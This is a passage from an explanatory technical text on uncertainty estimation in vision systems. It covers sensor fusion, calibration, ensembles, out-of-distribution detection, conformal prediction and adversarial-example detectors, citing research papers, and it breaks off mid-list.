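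If glare raises the camera's error to 20 metres while the radar's stays at 4, the right weights give an error of 3.9 metres. A system that keeps using its clear-weather weights is typically wrong by almost 19 metres, because those weights favour the camera. Radar is most useful when the camera fails, but only if the system detects the failure, so a car with both sensors needs to detect degraded vision just as a car with only cameras does.

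The comparison with people shows that something with a human brain can drive by sight, but not that current software can. People also crash in fog and low sun, and when they can't see they can lower the visor, move their heads or slow down. A car can have sensors that people lack, so it would be strange to limit it to human eyesight in the conditions where eyesight is worst.

A better argument for cameras is that a car can't do without them. Only a camera can read signs and tell the colour of a traffic light, so a car whose cameras are blinded can't keep driving normally, even if it has other sensors. Past experience with radar is also mixed. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles while using Autopilot, an older and separate system. The investigation started with 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones, according to Digital Trends.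 Tesla had only just begun to drop radar, so most of those cars probably had one that didn't prevent the crash. Many of the emergency vehicles were stationary, and car radars of that kind have been weakest at detecting stationary objects.

A second sensor can be useful even if it can't replace the camera. When fog or glare obscures the cameras' view, the car has to slow down without hitting whatever is in front of it, and radar can still measure the distance and speed of a moving vehicle ahead. In the further crashes that Tesla's answers revealed, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA has not said whether radar would have prevented these crashes, which would depend partly on whether the vehicles ahead were moving.

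## Confidence and the two kinds of uncertainty

A car can combine a camera and a radar sensibly only if it has a good estimate of how wrong each is likely to be. For a classifier, the easiest estimate to get is its *confidence*, the probability it gives to its top answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car whose detection network can't confidently predict whether an obstacle is ahead. The car should then rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. This works only if the network is wrong more often when its confidence is low.

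### Measuring calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

for every p from 0 to 1. Of 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. Nobody can check this for every value of p, because a test may contain only one picture with a confidence of exactly 80.3%. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

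ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. The table shows an invented test with 1,000 pictures.

| Confidence | Pictures | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 100 | 50% | 48% | 2 points |
| 60–80% | 200 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 80–100% | 700 | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.2 percentage points. This classifier is overconfident because its confidence is higher than its accuracy in every bin.

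Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a classifier gives 65% confidence to each of 100 pictures and gets 75 right, and gives 75% confidence to each of another 100 and gets 65 right. In a single bin from 60% to 80%, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the gap is zero. If the bin were split at 70%, each half would show a gap of 10 points. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, call this a major limitation and add that ECE is sensitive to small test sets.

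The Brier score needs no bins. For each picture, it adds up the squared differences between the classifier's probabilities and the truth, which counts as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. It then averages these sums over all pictures, and lower scores are better. If a classifier gives 80% to "cat" and 20% to "dog", it scores 0.08 when the animal is a cat and 1.28 when it is a dog. At 99% and 1%, the scores would be 0.0002 and 1.96, so the extra confidence improves the score slightly when the answer is right but worsens it much more when the answer is wrong.

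### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were much more accurate than those of the 1990s but usually overconfident. A likely reason is that once a network classifies almost every training picture correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those pictures rose. Deeper and wider networks also tended to be worse calibrated, although Guo and colleagues don't claim to have proved the cause.

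The remedy they recommend is *temperature scaling*, which divides every score by the same number T before the softmax:

p(class i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

In the earlier example of the pedestrian, the cyclist and the lamp post, a temperature of 2 turns 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2% into 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. A temperature below 1 would make the classifier more confident. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled pictures kept out of training, and finding it takes a fraction of a second. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

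| Network | Pictures | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |

CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. On it, a more flexible correction, which mixes the scores of all the classes, raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.49%. The correction had so many adjustable numbers that it fitted the quirks of the small set of pictures used to choose them.

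### Calibration on unfamiliar pictures

Temperature scaling assumes that the pictures a classifier receives in use resemble those on which engineers tuned T. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by measuring accuracy and calibration on increasingly degraded pictures. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) cite that study in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* as evidence that a calibrated network can still be confidently wrong after such a distribution shift. They warn that good calibration on ordinary pictures only weakly predicts calibration on shifted ones.

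Some newer classifiers don't follow this pattern. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) report that *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found vision transformers better calibrated than their predecessors and less affected by distribution shift. They then compared three older designs with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the older transformer.

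On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs gathered in the same way as the original, the older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points and the newer networks' fell by 2.2 to 3.7. The newer networks improved partly because they started out underconfident, and a shift in the data tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy.

Because of this, temperature scaling can make calibration worse. Suppose a network classifies 90% of clear pictures correctly but is only 80% confident. In fog its accuracy falls to 78% and its confidence to 76%, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated. If an engineer had first raised its confidence on clear pictures to 90%, its confidence in fog might be 86%, which is 8 points too high. Hekler and colleagues saw this effect in EVA. On the two most severe levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points.

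The advantage of the newer designs also depends on what they were trained on. When Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt and BEiT to photographs of skin lesions and then degraded the photographs, calibration error rose along with classification error, as it had in older networks on ordinary photographs. They attribute the newer networks' earlier robustness to training on vast numbers of similar pictures rather than to their design.

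Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner or wildlife photographs from a different place. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For a single network, adding a few unrelated pictures, in this case photographs of textures, to the calibration set worked best. But changes that improved calibration on shifted pictures often worsened it on ordinary ones.

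The classifiers in these two studies have a fixed list of classes. A vision-language model can also classify pictures without further training, by matching each picture to class names. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.43% for such a classifier over ten image datasets. The ECE ranged from 1.60% to 9.12% across the datasets, so the average is a poor guide to any one use.

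### What an average leaves open

Even perfect calibration only describes accuracy across a group of pictures, not the chance of being right about each one. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident in its labels for 1,000 pictures, and 900 of the labels are correct. Daytime scenes make up 800 of the pictures, and it labels 784 of them correctly. The other 200 show night scenes, and it labels 116 of them correctly. Its accuracy is therefore 98% by day and 58% by night, so 90% confidence is far too high for the night pictures. Engineers could calibrate the two groups separately, but each group would still contain easier and harder pictures.

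A calibrated classifier may not separate easy pictures from hard ones. One that gives 70% confidence to every picture and classifies 70% of them correctly has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for finding mistakes.

The problem is worse when an attacker chooses the picture. The classifier in the example misreads 100 of the 1,000 pictures. If an attacker finds one of them and shows it repeatedly, the classifier will be wrong every time with 90% confidence. Guo and colleagues define calibration as an average over the whole distribution of pictures, and their methods assume that test pictures come from that distribution. Adversarial examples come from a deliberate search for errors, so calibration doesn't indicate how often the classifier will get them right.

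Temperature scaling does not prevent adversarial errors either. It never changes the network's top answer, so a panda mislabelled "gibbon" keeps that label. Raising the temperature only makes a confident wrong answer harder to produce. With two classes, 99% confidence requires the winning score to lead by 4.6 at a temperature of 1 and by 9.2 at a temperature of 2. An attacker who knows the temperature can aim for the larger lead.

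### Two sources of doubt

When a classifier gives 50% to "sidewinder" and 50% to "Saharan horned viper", its uncertainty may be *aleatoric*, coming from the photograph, or *epistemic*, coming from gaps in what it has learned. More training pictures of snakes could reduce only the epistemic part. Resolving an ambiguous photograph may require another camera angle.

One set of probabilities can't reveal which kind is present, but a comparison of several networks can help. The usual method measures uncertainty by *entropy*:

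H(p) = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

The sum runs over the classes c, and the unit is the bit. A certain answer has an entropy of zero, and a 50/50 split between two classes has an entropy of one bit. For a group of networks, called an *ensemble*, the total uncertainty is the entropy of their average prediction, and it splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each network's prediction) + mutual information

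The first part is the uncertainty in the networks' individual predictions, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, the mutual information, comes from disagreement among the networks and estimates epistemic uncertainty.

| Predictions for classes A and B | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every network gives 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half are certain of A, half are certain of B | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
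| Half give 80/20, half give 20/80 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

Every row has the same average prediction, so a system that passes on only the average loses the difference between them. When every network gives 50/50, each prediction is as uncertain as the average, and the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. When half the networks predict A with certainty and half predict B, no single prediction is uncertain. The whole bit is then epistemic, because at least half of the networks must have learned something wrong.

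### Where the different predictions come from

In principle, the different predictions should come from every set of weights that fits the training data. A *Bayesian neural network* starts with a probability for each possible set of weights w and updates it in the light of the data. It then averages the predictions:

p(answer | picture, data) = ∫ p(answer | picture, w) × p(w | data) dw

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network of useful size. One approximation, variational inference, replaces each weight with a bell curve, which doubles the number of values to learn. The program then draws several sets of weights from these curves for every picture. Another, Markov chain Monte Carlo, samples the possible weights more accurately but takes far more computation.

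*Dropout sampling* is a simpler way to estimate uncertainty. Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off random units so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one. If dropout stays on after training, the same picture produces a slightly different answer on each run, and the spread of the answers indicates uncertainty.

A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random starting weights. Gillis and Trappenberg call it the gold standard in practice. They explain that independently trained networks reach quite different solutions, while dropout and the usual variational methods cover only small variations on one solution and tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

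*Single-pass* methods estimate uncertainty from one run of the model. Some measure how far the model's internal representation of a picture lies from those of the training pictures and treat a large distance as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

| Method | Cost of training | Cost per picture | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational Bayesian network | About 2 networks | One run per sample | Stays near one solution |
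| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Very high | One run per sample | Hard to scale up |
| Dropout sampling | 1 network | One run per sample | Stays near one solution |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 networks | 5 runs | Cost |
| Single-pass methods | About 1 network | 1 run | Sensitive to design and training choices |

With a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, an ensemble of five networks needs 150 network runs a second, so the amount of computation matters in a car. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights need fewer computing resources, but the members can become too similar for their disagreement to be a useful measure of uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the members of one such design, BatchEnsemble, computed nearly the same thing.

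Researchers disagree about how much of the ensemble's advantage is real. Some studies cited by Gillis and Trappenberg found that the advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated. Roschewitz and colleagues tested this and found that ensembles improved calibration on both ordinary and shifted pictures, whichever correction they used. On shifted pictures, calibrating each network before combining them worked better than calibrating the combination.

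Agreement within an ensemble is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks trained on the same images can make the same mistakes. Adversarial examples also often transfer from one network to another. If all five networks in an ensemble classify an altered image of a panda as a gibbon with certainty, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero.

### Objections to the split

Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. The same doubt can change category when the features or the type of model change. Suppose two snakes differ only in colour. For a system with a black-and-white camera, the doubt between them is aleatoric, because no number of black-and-white pictures would remove it. A network with a colour camera that had seen too few examples would have the same doubt, but there it would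 be epistemic. The type of model matters too, because a classifier too simple to learn the difference between two species will keep confusing them however much data it gets, and its limits will look like noise in the pictures.

The split can still be useful even if this objection is right. An engineer with a given camera and network wants to know whether more training pictures would help, and that question has an answer, even if the answer would change with a different camera. But calling a picture's uncertainty "irreducible" makes sense only if one says for which system.

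A more practical objection is that the estimates mix up the two kinds of uncertainty. If two networks give 60/40 and 40/60, they favour different classes, yet the entropy formula assigns 0.97 bits to aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.03 to epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Wimmer and colleagues (2023) for the general problem: mutual information stays low when each network spreads its probability widely, even if the networks spread it differently. Similarly, if none of the networks has learned to recognise an animal and each gives 50/50, the formula counts the whole bit as aleatoric, although more training could remove it.

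Schweighofer and colleagues (2023) responded by comparing the networks in pairs. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty averages a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs i and j:

average of Σ pᵢ(c) × log₂(pᵢ(c) / pⱼ(c))

For the networks at 60/40 and 40/60, the result is 0.06 bits, twice the mutual information. But the measure has no upper limit. A single class can dominate the result if one network gives it almost no chance and another gives it a substantial one, and the result is infinite if half the networks give A a probability of 1 and the other half give B a probability of 1. A related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can't exceed one bit for any pair of networks. It is also less sensitive, and gives only about 0.015 bits for the networks at 60/40 and 40/60. Gillis and Trappenberg don't choose a best measure, because which one works best in practice depends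 on the ensemble and on how the pictures have changed.

Another response is to derive the two estimates from different sources rather than from the same predictions. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a single-pass method, estimates epistemic uncertainty from how unusual a picture's internal representation is and aleatoric uncertainty from the entropy of the network's answer. It can then flag a strange animal as unfamiliar even if the network labels it confidently. The separation is incomplete, because the entropy of an answer about an unfamiliar picture still reflects poor learning as well as ambiguity.

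### Confidence in words and in repeated answers

These methods require a fixed list of classes, which a vision-language model doesn't have. The probabilities it assigns to words are also a poor measure of its confidence in a claim. So researchers have tried asking the model how confident it is, or asking the same question many times and comparing the answers.

Asking a model how confident it is takes little effort, but Gillis and Trappenberg call such self-reports fragile. In language models, their calibration varies widely and gets worse under distribution shift or with deliberately misleading prompts. This evidence comes from text, so the figures may differ for questions about images. There is little reason to expect better calibration there, though, because Asadi and colleagues found that leading models often described a missing image without expressing any doubt.

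A better-known way of comparing repeated answers is *semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. It groups the answers by meaning before calculating the entropy. If a model is asked "What is the cat sitting on?" ten times and answers "sofa" five times, "couch" three times and "chair" twice, the entropy of the words is 1.49 bits. Treating "sofa" and "couch" as one answer reduces it to 0.72 bits.

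*FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) combines the spread of a model's answers with an estimate of how ambiguous the question and picture are. Zhang and Carlone tested it on LLaVA-1.5-13B, a vision-language model from 2023, and sampled 50 answers to each question. The model represents each answer internally as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. FUSE measures the volume that the 50 points span, which is small when the answers are alike, and gives more weight to answers to which the model assigned low probability. Zhang and Carlone regard this weighted volume as the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

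To estimate the aleatoric part, FUSE uses a trained addition to CLIP, the model that supplies LLaVA's vision. CLIP normally turns a picture or a text into a single point, but the addition turns it into a cloud of possible points, which is wider when the input is more ambiguous. FUSE then combines this estimate from the input with the estimate from the answers, using the same weighting that suits readings from a camera and a radar. The final score is the combined estimate plus a margin for its remaining uncertainty.

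Zhang and Carlone tested how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones on three sets of questions about pictures. Each figure below is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would give 0.5. UMPIRE, from 2025, also measures the spread of sampled answers, and Neighborhood Consistency checks whether the answer stays the same when another model rephrases the question.

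| Method | VQAv2 | OKVQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSE | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |
| UMPIRE | 0.862 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.840 | 0.712 | 0.757 |
| Neighborhood Consistency | 0.761 | 0.512 | 0.660 |
| FUSE, answers only | 0.853 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| FUSE, input only | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.283 |

FUSE was also the best calibrated, with an ECE of 3.7% to 4.1%, compared with 4.1% to 4.4% for UMPIRE. Most of FUSE's success comes from the answers. Its estimate of ambiguity in the input did much worse than guessing when used alone, because it tended to give higher uncertainty to questions that the model got right. Reversing its ranking would give a score of 0.770 on OKVQA, slightly better than the full method. Yet when Zhang and Carlone sorted the questions into bins by this estimate, errors tended to increase with it. These two results are hard to reconcile, so it is doubtful that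 the estimate measures ambiguity.

The names of the two parts are also open to question. All 50 answers come from one model with one set of weights. Under the entropy formula, an ensemble of one has no disagreement between members, so all its uncertainty would count as aleatoric, but Zhang and Carlone call the variation in its answers epistemic. Either label can be wrong for a particular picture, since the answers may vary because the picture is ambiguous or because the model has learned too little.

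Repeated answers also fail to reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. When asked when an aircraft in a photograph was made, LLaVA kept answering "1940", and FUSE gave an uncertainty of only 0.03. Zhang and Carlone identify the aircraft as a Junkers built in 1930. When the model kept giving the same calorie count for a meal, FUSE's uncertainty was 0.10, but the average probability of the model's words was 0.62, which indicated some of the doubt that the repetition hid.

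Both failures involved numbers, and Zhang and Carlone plan to investigate this pattern further. Similarly, if a model answers "four" every time someone asks how many legs a five-legged dog has, any method that relies only on how much its answers vary would give it a low uncertainty score.

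## Unfamiliar inputs and the option not to answer

An input is *unfamiliar* to a model when it differs from the training data in a way that makes the model's answers unreliable. For example, a clear photograph of a kangaroo is unfamiliar to a classifier trained only to label pedestrians, cyclists and lamp posts. The photograph isn't ambiguous, because anyone who knows the animal can name it, and training the classifier on kangaroos would remove the problem. More training wouldn't resolve an ambiguous image, such as a dark shape in fog that could be a person or a post. A kangaroo in thick fog can be both unfamiliar and ambiguous.

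Researchers call unfamiliar inputs *out-of-distribution*. Some, such as a kangaroo, belong to none of the listed classes, so any label would be wrong and the system should give none. Others, such as a pedestrian in a carnival costume, do belong to a listed class, and a good classifier would recognise them. A change in the whole mix of inputs, such as when a car moves from a sunny city to a snowy one, is called a *distribution shift*.

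### Shortcuts

A classifier can fail on a known object in a new setting because it has learned a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training pictures but isn't part of the object. Suppose 95% of the cows in a training set stand on grass. A network that identifies cows by grass alone gets 95% of the cow pictures right but misses every cow on a beach. An ordinary test set barely exposes the fault because it usually comes from the same source, so most of its cows stand on grass too. Height in the frame is a similar shortcut, which misled models about distance in Zou and Marttinen's tests.

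Two photograph collections from 2019 tested classifiers outside their usual settings. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues had people photograph household objects at home, in odd positions, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues gathered unaltered photographs and kept only those that one standard network got wrong. Another standard network classified about 2% of them correctly. That score is low partly because of how the photographs were chosen, since similar networks tend to make similar mistakes.

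In 2021 Radford and colleagues reported much higher scores for CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures. It got 77.1% of ImageNet-A and 72.3% of ObjectNet right, while an older network with the same accuracy on ImageNet got 2.7% and 32.6%. CLIP had trained on 400 million pictures from the internet, so odd angles and backgrounds may have been more familiar to it.

### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

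A classifier's confidence can approach 100%, rather than fall, as inputs become less like its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common kind, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The ReLU units in these networks pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero.

Each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network's scores follow a simple linear formula. Now multiply every value in an input by a growing number α. Only a finite number of on-off patterns exist, and past some point the pattern stops changing. From there on,

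score of class k = α × s_k + a_k

where s_k and a_k are fixed numbers. The class with the largest s_k pulls ahead of the others without limit, and softmax turns the growing lead into a probability close to 1. With two classes, slopes of 0.5 and 0.3 and no constants, the confidence is 55% when α is 1, 88% when α is 10 and 99.8% when α is 30.

Temperature scaling only delays this. At a temperature of 2, the confidence reaches 99.8% when α is 60. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the confidence is high. Hein and colleagues contrast these networks with an older design whose scores depend on the distance to the training examples. Far from all of them, the scores fade and every class gets nearly the same probability.

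The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested images of random noise, multiplying their pixel values until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of 8.1. After they clipped the values to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images.

The problem was milder with real photographs. The network's average confidence fell from 94.9% on CIFAR-10's test pictures to between 73.8% and 80.0% on four other collections, but that was still far too high for pictures outside the network's ten classes.

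### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs calculates a number for each picture and flags the picture if the number passes a threshold. *Score-based* detectors calculate it from the classifier's final scores. The simplest uses the highest probability, but softmax discards information that could help. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of −6, −8 and −9. The energy score keeps the difference:

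energy score = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

With the sign chosen here, a higher value means a more familiar picture. The first set of scores gives 4.2 and the second gives −5.8. If familiar pictures usually produce high values, −5.8 is a warning that the picture may be unfamiliar, even though the classifier's confidence is 84.4% in both cases.

*Distance-based* detectors compare the network's internal representation of a picture with those of the training pictures. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the picture lies from the centre of a class, in units of that class's normal spread. If the representations of cats typically vary by 2 units in one direction and by 0.5 in another, a picture 3 units from the centre in the first direction is 1.5 spreads away. A picture 3 units away in the second direction is 6 spreads away, which is a much stronger sign that it isn't a familiar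 cat.

The entropy of the classifier's answer is a less suitable measure of unfamiliarity, because it is also high for ambiguous pictures. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that it can be misleading. A cat half hidden by fog may have a higher entropy than a clear picture of an unfamiliar animal, such as a kangaroo. A detector would then flag the cat and miss the kangaroo.

A third approach is to train the network on *outliers*, pictures known to belong to none of its classes, and penalise it for being confident about them. Hein and colleagues used blurred random noise and scrambled pictures as outliers. In the stronger version of their method, they also searched for the small alteration to each noise picture that made the network most confident, as in adversarial training.

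Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar picture gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Another measure is how many unfamiliar pictures the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The table gives results for the CIFAR-10 network, with confidence as the detector's score.

| Unfamiliar pictures | AUROC, ordinary training | Wrongly accepted | AUROC, trained on noise | Wrongly accepted |
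|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.850 | 78.3% | 0.981 | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 71.5% | 0.852 | 71.1% |
| Random noise | 0.827 | 81.8% | 1.000 | 0.0% |

Training on noise made the network reject noise and made it much better at rejecting images of house numbers. It made no real difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like CIFAR-10's but show different subjects. A detector that succeeds on pictures that look different can therefore still fail on a new animal photographed in the usual way. Gillis and Trappenberg report that starting from a strong pretrained network can greatly improve detection in these harder cases.

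The detector performs well on pictures of house numbers, but it also flags 5% of familiar pictures. If pictures of house numbers were rare, most of its warnings would therefore be false.

### Limits on learning to detect what was never seen

Training on outliers covers only the outliers someone thought to include. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended work from 2022 on whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. They describe the inputs that a system meets in use as a mixture:

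D = (1 − π) × D_in + π × D_out

Inputs come from a mixture of two distributions, D_in for familiar inputs and D_out for unfamiliar ones, and π is the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is *learnable* for a set of such mixtures if some training procedure gets ever closer to the best available detector as the number of training examples grows, at a rate that holds for every mixture in the set.

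If every mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is possible, detection isn't learnable for any model that can do more than give every input the same answer. The difficulty comes from overlap between the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network trains on photographs of huskies. In one town the unfamiliar animals are wolves, some of which look exactly like huskies in a photograph, and in another they are parrots. The best detector for the first town may need to reject some husky-like pictures, while the best one for the second should accept them all. The training photographs are the same for both towns, so the network can't learn from them which pictures to reject.

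Fang and colleagues prove that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a model of limited flexibility can't learn to tell them apart if it can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but there are 256^3,072 possible pictures of CIFAR-10's size. For a single familiar class, the theory also requires a model that can represent almost every way of dividing those pictures into familiar and unfamiliar.

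According to the theory, detection can still succeed under narrower conditions, such as when unfamiliar pictures differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. That fits the contrast between house numbers and CIFAR-100 in the earlier experiment. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. The strict definition of learnability requires the same rate of learning in every case. They show that several negative results become positive if the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. This is encouraging in principle, but engineers who don't know which case applies may still not know when they have enough training data.

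### Declining to answer

A system that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong can *abstain*, by giving no answer or by handing the case to a person. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers. Raising the confidence required for an answer usually lowers both coverage and the error rate among the answers. The table shows an invented test with 1,000 pictures.

| Confidence required | Coverage | Errors | Error rate among answers |
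|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 5% |
| 95% | 50% | 10 | 2% |

The best threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. If the classifier's confidence p is well calibrated, it should answer when

(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of abstaining

If an error costs 20 times as much as asking a person, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is above 95%. In the table, answering everything costs 2,000 units, a threshold of 80% costs 1,000, and a threshold of 95% costs 700. The calculation holds only if asking a person always costs the same, which may not be true when a radiologist receives 500 extra scans in one morning.

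Abstention can only be as good as the confidence estimate it relies on. In the earlier example, the classifier was 90% confident in both day and night scenes, but it was right 98% of the time by day and 58% by night. Declining every night scene would leave 80% coverage and a 2% error rate. No confidence threshold could achieve this, because the classifier is equally confident in both kinds of scene. An overconfident classifier also answers unfamiliar inputs that it should decline. If fog lowers its accuracy but not its confidence, coverage stays the same and the error rate rises unnoticed.

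### Conformal prediction

Instead of choosing between one label and none, a system can report a set of plausible labels. *Conformal prediction* builds the set so that it contains the correct label at a chosen rate. Suppose engineers accept a 10% error rate and have 99 labelled calibration pictures that they kept out of training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on each of the 99 pictures and calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
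2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the 90th smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new picture, calculate the score of every possible label and keep each label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. A classifier that gives 84.4% to "pedestrian", 11.4% to "cyclist" and 4.2% to "lamp post" reports only "pedestrian". It reports all three labels for the object scored as 45% "vehicle", 30% "bicycle" and 25% "pedestrian", so the rest of the car's software still receives "pedestrian" as a possibility.

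The reason for using the 90th score is a matter of counting. The new picture also has a score for its correct label, which makes 100 scores in all. If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct label when that rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90% of the time. The 89th score would give only 89%. With n calibration pictures and an error target of α, the rule is to take the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

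P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any classifier, but a poor one needs larger sets, and one that has learned nothing may have to include nearly every label.

The 90% probability is an average over the choice of both the calibration pictures and the new picture. Once engineers have chosen their 99 calibration pictures, the true rate at which the prediction sets contain the correct label is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90%. A larger calibration set would reduce this variation. The guarantee also doesn't cover each kind of picture separately, so the prediction sets may contain the correct label much more often by day than by night and still meet the 90% target.

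This guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the 100 pictures is equally likely, so nothing sets the new one apart. Gillis and Trappenberg note that distribution shift violates this assumption. If the calibration pictures show clear days and the new one shows fog, its score will probably be among the highest, and the correct label may be missing from the set far more than 10% of the time. If the new picture shows a kangaroo, the correct label isn't on the list of possible answers. An empty set would be a warning, but the set can't be empty here, because the three probabilities add up to 1 and at least one of them must therefore be 33% or more, above the 15% needed for inclusion.

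An attacker violates exchangeability by choosing the picture for its effect on the classifier. Any alteration that pushes "panda" below 15% removes the correct label from the set, and the attacker can use that picture every time. Randomized smoothing guarantees that small alterations won't change an answer, but ordinary conformal prediction has no such guarantee.

### Detecting adversarial inputs

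A classifier that can't label adversarial examples correctly might still reject them, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs is poorly suited to finding them, because an adversarial example lies very close to a familiar picture. When Hein and colleagues attacked their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.034, which means it was almost always more confident about the altered pictures than about real ones. Training on noise raised the AUROC to 0.512, about the same as guessing.

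Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Three of the detectors used a second network trained to recognise adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, two of these caught at least 98% of attacks by someone unaware of the detector. On the harder pictures in CIFAR-10, however, catching 70% of attacks meant also flagging 40% of ordinary pictures.

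An attacker who knew about either of these detectors could evade it every time. On images of digits, the alterations needed to be only about 10% larger than they would be without the detector. Of the ten methods, five gave no extra protection against a fully informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Attackers could also succeed without access to the trained detector by practising on a similar one of their own. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples were not intrinsic to them.

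Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a mathematical reason for caution. Suppose a detector is robust up to a limit ε. It labels an original picture correctly, and for every alteration within ε it either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. Anyone could then use it to build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2:

1. Give the picture to the detector, and use its label if it gives one.
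2. If it rejects the picture, search all the pictures within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use that label.

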